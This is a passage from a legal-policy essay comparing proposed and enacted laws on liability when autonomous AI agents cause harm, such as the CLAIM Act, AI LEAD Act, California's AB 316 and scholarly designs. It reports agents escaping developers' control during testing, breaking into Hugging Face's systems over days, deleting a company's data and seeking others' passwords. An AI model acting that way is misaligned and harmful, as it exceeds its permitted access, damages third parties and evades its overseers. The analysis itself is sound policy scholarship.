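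Many incidents never lead to a lawsuit because the victims do not know about them. Hugging Face detected its intruder and went public before OpenAI understood what had happened, but a smaller company might have noticed nothing. California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible examples of agents behaving problematically. The two figures cannot be compared because nobody has published a common definition of an incident, and companies that search their logs more thoroughly will find more incidents. Until regulators can check such counts, they cannot tell whether a developer that reports few incidents is careful, lucky or not looking for them.

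## Laws and proposals written for AI

The US hacking statute fits the Hugging Face breach badly because it requires someone to have meant to break in. Legislators and scholars have since proposed rules for AI that deal with the missing state of mind, but few are law. Some proposals remove state of mind as a condition of liability. Others replace it with a duty of care, attribute the machine's conduct to a company, or stop the company from blaming the machine.

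### Liability despite reasonable care

On 7 October 2026, Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Stanciuc reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026) that the draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) that it would also make it easier for third parties to sue.

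The car rental firms in the PocketOS case were third parties, so under such a rule they would not have to prove carelessness or establish what the agent was trying to do. They would still have to prove that the agent caused their losses. A court would also have to decide whether the "developer" was Anthropic, which trained the model, or Anysphere, which built the agent, or both.

Another congressional discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). A company accused of hacking can usually defend itself by showing that nobody there intended it, but under the draft the same evidence could help the victim. In early December 2026 the draft had one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

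The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures to adopt. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, wants the law to treat frontier AI as "an ultra-hazardous activity", but only when it causes a catastrophe. Its summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), counts any of the following as catastrophic, in a single event or over any 12 months:

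- at least 100 deaths
- serious injuries to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion in property damage

The rule would cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and powerful enough to cause such harm. Only the companies that train or control these models would be liable, and deployers, universities and end users would be exempt. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect, so a developer could dispute little except what caused the harm and whether the harm was large enough for the rule to apply.

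If each unwanted deletion costs a customer $20,000, agents would have to make 50,000 of them in a year to reach $1 billion, and a court would have to accept that lost data is damaged property. The bill therefore targets disasters, which developers are least likely to be able to pay for, so it would need compulsory insurance to work well. A broader New Jersey bill would treat chatbots as products and make their providers strictly liable, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*.

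### A duty of care in place of intent

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to amend the hacking statute itself. They announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, the day after Hawley chaired a hearing on rogue agents. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, reports that it would impose criminal and civil liability on two groups:

- **Operators** who know that their agent will recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
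- **Developers** who know or should know that their agent can hack, and who fail to put reasonable safeguards in place.

The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases against both. "Should know" is the wording of a negligence standard. Two days before the announcement, Hawley described a bill about reckless design and deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A violation of the developer clause that 葉 describes would be considerably easier to prove than recklessness.

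OpenAI was measuring its agents' ability to hack when they broke into Hugging Face, so it could hardly deny knowing that they could hack. A court would instead have to decide whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable, given the earlier escapes. That question is about the company's decisions, and OpenAI's own timeline provides much of the evidence.

The operator clause is less clear. If "recklessly" describes the agent, a court would again have to decide what the agent was aware of. The word makes more sense if it describes the operator's decision to run the agent.

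Murphy has said that executives could go to prison, but prison is hard to justify for carelessness alone. The bill would be fairer if it kept "should have known" for civil claims and required actual awareness for prison sentences.

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* covers many more kinds of harm. Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced it on 29 September 2025 as *S. 2937* (2025), and it went to the Judiciary Committee. It has not become law. It would create a federal product liability claim against a developer that did any of the following:

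- failed to take reasonable care over the product's design
- failed to take reasonable care over instructions or warnings
- broke an express promise about the product
- sold or distributed it in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition

A developer would be strictly liable for such a defective condition even if it "exercised all possible care". The first two claims depend on carelessness by the developer instead of intent.

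The bill defines "design" to include "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product". A developer could not escape liability by saying that a model's habit of searching for other people's passwords emerged in training and was never part of the design. This would settle, in the victim's favour, one of the hardest questions about applying product liability to language models.

To win a design claim, a victim would usually have to prove that there was a reasonable alternative design, as under the *Restatement (Third)*. A court could waive this requirement if the design was manifestly unreasonable, and could infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause. The developer could defend against a warning claim by showing that the risk was obvious to users, though the bill presumes that risks are not obvious to children.

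"Harm" includes financial injury, so the rental firms' lost bookings would count. But the clause on who may sue lists only government lawyers, individuals and classes of individuals. A rental firm that is a company would therefore have suffered a harm the Act recognises, but would not clearly have the right to sue. This looks like a drafting mistake, since another heading refers to "harm to business or consumer".

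A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. It might also have to pay in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, though it could then try to recover the money. Developers could not use contracts to waive these rights. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary for the sponsors, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, stresses that companies could still choose their own safety measures.

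Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a Republican draft from March 2026, would also impose a duty on chatbot developers. They would have to "exercise reasonable care" to prevent "reasonably foreseeable" harms to users, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that the draft would override some state AI rules but let states adopt stronger protections.

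### Attributing the conduct to a company

A 2025 Rhode Island Senate bill would have made the developer of an AI model strictly liable to people who were not using the model if it did something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if done by an adult of sound mind. The rule would have applied only if neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. The bill did not pass that year.

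This resembles Diamantis's proposal to judge a company's software as if employees had done the same work. Including negligence makes the comparison much easier, because a court can find a deletion careless without deciding what the agent wanted. The rental firms would therefore have had a good claim against the developer over the PocketOS deletion, though PocketOS itself would not, because it was the user.

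Florida's proposal goes further and would hold companies criminally liable for their chatbots' part in crimes. According to Forkast, it ties liability to practical control, so developers could not easily shift responsibility to users if a system's design or safety settings had contributed to the crime. Ordinary accomplice law is narrower because it usually requires the helper to have intended to help with the crime. A company whose chatbot answers millions of people does not intend to help a particular killer.

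If the proposal attributes the chatbot's conduct to the company but keeps the usual mental element, prosecutors will still have to prove what somebody at the company knew. Without that element, a court could convict a company as a killer's accomplice because its safety filter failed. A separate offence of recklessly releasing a dangerous system would describe the fault more accurately.

Since 2024, Utah has had a much narrower criminal rule, under which a person who intentionally prompts a generative AI system to commit an offence can be guilty of that offence. The rule depends on the human's intent, and the prompt is often good evidence of it. It therefore works best when the machine did what someone asked, and it doesn't address an agent that broke the law without being prompted to.

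### Stopping companies from blaming the machine

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

The law creates no new claim, so a victim still has to prove negligence, a defect or whatever else the claim requires. It may also have less effect than it seems to, because a developer can use much the same evidence to argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, instead of arguing that the agent acted by itself. The law still matters because an autonomy defense would excuse even a company that knew its agents kept escaping, and that company could not defend itself by calling another escape unforeseeable.

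Utah had passed a similar law in 2024. A company accused of breaking the state's consumer protection laws cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement or carried out the act. The Future of Life Institute (2026) wants to go slightly further. Its catastrophic-harm bill and a separate model bill on product liability would both stop a company from arguing in its defense that an AI model seemed to have intent of its own. Victims could still use that apparent intent as evidence that the model was dangerous.

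Texas kept intent as a requirement in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, also in force since January 2026. The Act prohibits developing or deploying a system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, so a company that carelessly builds a chatbot that encourages suicide does not break this rule. The Act also protects companies that discover a violation through their own testing, a feature that supporters of stricter laws could copy.

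### The Hugging Face breach under each rule

The same breach would raise a different dispute under each of these rules:

| Rule | What someone would have to prove against OpenAI | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Existing hacking statute | Someone intentionally accessed Hugging Face's computers | As far as anyone knows, no human meant to |
| CLAIM Act draft | OpenAI's agents caused the harm | Putting a price on the harm |
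| Catastrophic-harm model bill | The harm was catastrophic | Nobody has reported harm on that scale |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | OpenAI should have known its agents could hack, and lacked reasonable safeguards | Staff had just repaired the service |
| AI LEAD Act | The design was careless or the product was defective | The main model was not on sale |
| Rhode Island bill | A human who did the same would have committed a wrong | OpenAI was also the user and might have anticipated the breach |
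| California's AB 316 | Whatever the underlying claim requires | Proving carelessness or knowledge |

The AI LEAD Act is hard to apply to the breach because it judges a product's design and defects "at the time of sale or distribution", and an unreleased research model carried out most of the breach. A law about products can easily miss systems that a company uses only internally, which may be its most capable. A rule about operating an agent, like Hawley and Murphy's, does not have this gap.

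### Designs from legal scholars

Gervais and Nay propose a multi-factor test for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. They would then attribute the result to a person or company. In their experiments, they looked for signs such as persistence and a change of method after a setback, which a court could examine without inspecting the model's internals. The Hugging Face agents would look purposeful on such a test because they spent days looking for a way in, while the PocketOS deletion would look much less so because it was a single command.

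A list of factors lets courts adapt to new systems, but outcomes are hard to predict when the factors conflict, because two judges could read the same logs and reach opposite conclusions. The test seems most useful for deciding whether a company should pay more because its agent acted like a deliberate wrongdoer, and least useful as the basis for a criminal conviction.

A scholarly proposal from June 2026 would base liability on which parts of an interaction the person planned and which the AI system planned. If a manager at the freight company tells the purchasing agent to log in to a rival's system with a particular password, the manager has planned the intrusion. If the manager asks only for cheaper fuel and the agent decides on its own to log in, the agent has planned the intrusion, and there is a stronger case for making the agent's developer pay.

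Courts could often establish this from a transcript, which makes the approach easier to apply than a search for intent. But it could reward people for giving vague instructions, which were associated with more cheating in Köbis and colleagues' experiments. A court would therefore have to consider both what the user typed and what the user could expect from a vague instruction. The transcript would also omit any planning the model did without writing it down.

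*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, proposes that the law impose duties on AI agents much as it does on people, but without giving the agents rights. The law would also require developers to design agents that obey those duties. The paper warns about "AI henchmen", agents so loyal that they would break the law for their users, and especially about governments using such agents.

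Giving AI agents legal duties would fill a gap in vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable only when its employee or agent has committed a wrong. If an AI agent breached a duty, the law could make a company pay for the breach. Courts would still need a functional test or an objective standard for duties that depend on a state of mind.

Legal rules are also often vague, and an agent that refuses whenever a lawyer might object would be useless. An agent can cause great harm without breaking any law. But developers can test compliance before release, for example by leaving a stranger's password where an agent will find it and checking whether the agent uses it. Failing such a test would give the developer clear notice of the problem, although passing would not prove that the agent will behave well when it detects no monitoring.

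### Legal personality

A more radical idea is to make the machine a legal person. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would be "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The resolution also mentioned compulsory insurance and compensation funds, but it did not change the law.

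More than 150 experts opposed making robots "electronic persons" in a 2018 open letter. *Of, for, and by the people* (Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, 2017) had already warned that people could use such "persons" to shield themselves from liability. A developer could transfer its riskiest work to an electronic person with no money, leaving victims with a defendant that could not pay.

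By October 2020 the European Parliament had changed its mind. In a new resolution, it saw no need to give AI systems legal personality and proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk systems, up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for certain other losses. Operators would not have been able to escape liability by blaming "an autonomous activity". California later barred a similar defense. Some American states have ruled out legal personality for AI altogether, as Idaho did in 2022 and Utah in 2024.

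Some scholars still favour limited rights. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that future systems with goals of their own might be safer if they could own property and make contracts, because they would have something to lose by fighting humans. This argument assumes the systems would have stable goals, which nobody can currently verify. For today's agents, legal personality would settle only whom to name as the defendant. A claimant alleging a deliberate wrong would still have to prove what the agent intended. Compulsory insurance for each agent would protect victims just as well if the developer were the defendant.

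### Europe's withdrawn directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that kept fault as the basis of liability but made evidence easier to obtain. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. They could also have presumed that a defendant's breach of a relevant duty of care caused the system's output or its failure to produce one. The victim would first have had to prove the breach, show that this link was reasonably likely, and show that the output or failure had caused the damage.

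If a deletion like the one at PocketOS had happened in Europe, the victim could have proved that the developer carelessly omitted a confirmation step. The court could then have presumed that this omission led to the deletion, without anyone having to explain the agent's reasoning. The developer could have tried to rebut the presumption.

The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement. Critics had argued that the proposal added little to the new product liability directive, which covers software and has its own presumptions in favour of claimants. But only natural persons can claim under that directive. The proposal would also have helped a business that lost its records, for example, if national law compensated that kind of loss.

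### The case against stricter liability

Critics of these bills worry most about innovation. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act would set back American AI and the economy. At the September 2026 hearing, Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the danger of falling behind China. The history of medical implants shows that liability can drive useful products off the market. But developers that do not pay for the harm they cause will release some products that do more harm than good. The risk of losing useful products is more a reason to target liability carefully than to avoid it.

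Open-weight models are a harder case because a developer that publishes a model's parameters cannot monitor, correct or withdraw every copy. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophic-harm bill would make such a developer liable for five years after release for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes. The foreseeability limit narrows the developer's liability but brings back an argument about fault.

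The AI LEAD Act treats open models harshly, perhaps inadvertently. It protects developers from strict liability for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification", but a change does not count if the developer authorised or reasonably anticipated it. Open licences commonly authorise modification, and every developer of an open model anticipates that some users will remove its safeguards. The developer could therefore remain liable for changes it cannot control. Supporters can reply that a developer who expects people to remove the safeguards should consider this before publishing the model. This argument is persuasive for models that could help cause a catastrophe, but much less so for small models that researchers share freely.

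Small firms have reason to worry about the same bill because it defines an AI system so broadly that a spreadsheet recommending how much stock to order might qualify. If a court cannot reach the developer of a foreign model, a small company that uses the model could also have to pay as if it had built it. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophic-harm bill avoids both problems by covering only the largest models and exempting deployers.

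Some critics want fewer state rules. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, has drafted a federal statute that would create one national framework for developers. In it, he blames the growing patchwork of state and local rules for discouraging innovation, especially among start-ups and open-source developers. The draft would leave the common law, consumer protection and criminal law in place, so ordinary negligence claims could continue, but states would have less room to impose special duties on how developers design or test models.

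The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, introduced in 2025 by the Republican senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect AI developers from certain claims when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their products. It would also require developers to publish model specifications. According to PYMNTS, the professionals would remain legally responsible for verifying the system's output. The exceptions in the U.S. Senate text include fraud and knowing misrepresentation, so a patient suing the developer might still have to prove a state of mind, though a human's rather than a machine's. This approach is dangerous because professionals cannot always check a system that outperforms them, as in the case of the radiologist who deferred to a more accurate system.

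Causation is a problem under every rule. If an attacker used advice from three chatbots and a public website, a court has to decide whether the attack would have happened without any one of them. Removing the need to prove fault does not settle that question, and it makes a wrong answer more consequential. Supporters of removing it can fairly reply that courts already divide responsibility among several causes, and that better logs would help with AI. The problem is much smaller when an AI agent carries out the harmful act itself.

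### Existing law or new rules

The Trump administration says it prefers existing liability law to new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) names Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks as supporters of this approach. Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (quoted by Stanciuc).

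Bessent's words, taken literally, describe strict liability. American law usually makes software creators pay for harm only if they were careless or their product was defective. Congress would have to pass something like the CLAIM Act to establish the rule he described.

One can reasonably argue for relying on general law first. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers could already hold AI companies accountable in civil cases. But he said that criminal laws requiring intent might be of limited use, and he urged Congress to make developers strictly liable. Arnold (2023) had warned senators three years earlier that courts, limited to the facts of each case, might respond too slowly.

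Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor, warned that an AI agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that nobody would be legally liable. This is true in some cases, but a developer that ignored repeated warnings could well be liable for negligence. The gap in liability is clearest when a developer took reasonable care and its agent harmed a stranger anyway. Whether the law should fill that gap depends on who ought to bear the remaining risk, and knowing the agent's intentions would not settle that.

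On 29 September 2026, AI executives signed a White House document about controls and audits that Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call. On 9 October, his new Super Intelligence Force told companies to "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" or face unspecified consequences, as Eastland reports. Courts cannot enforce a moral commitment, and the disclosure demand is hard to comply with because it does not define an incident. Congress could pass a disclosure law that defines an incident, sets a deadline and lists the records companies must keep. Prosecutors could then charge a company for missing the deadline or deleting the records, whatever its AI agent had meant to do.
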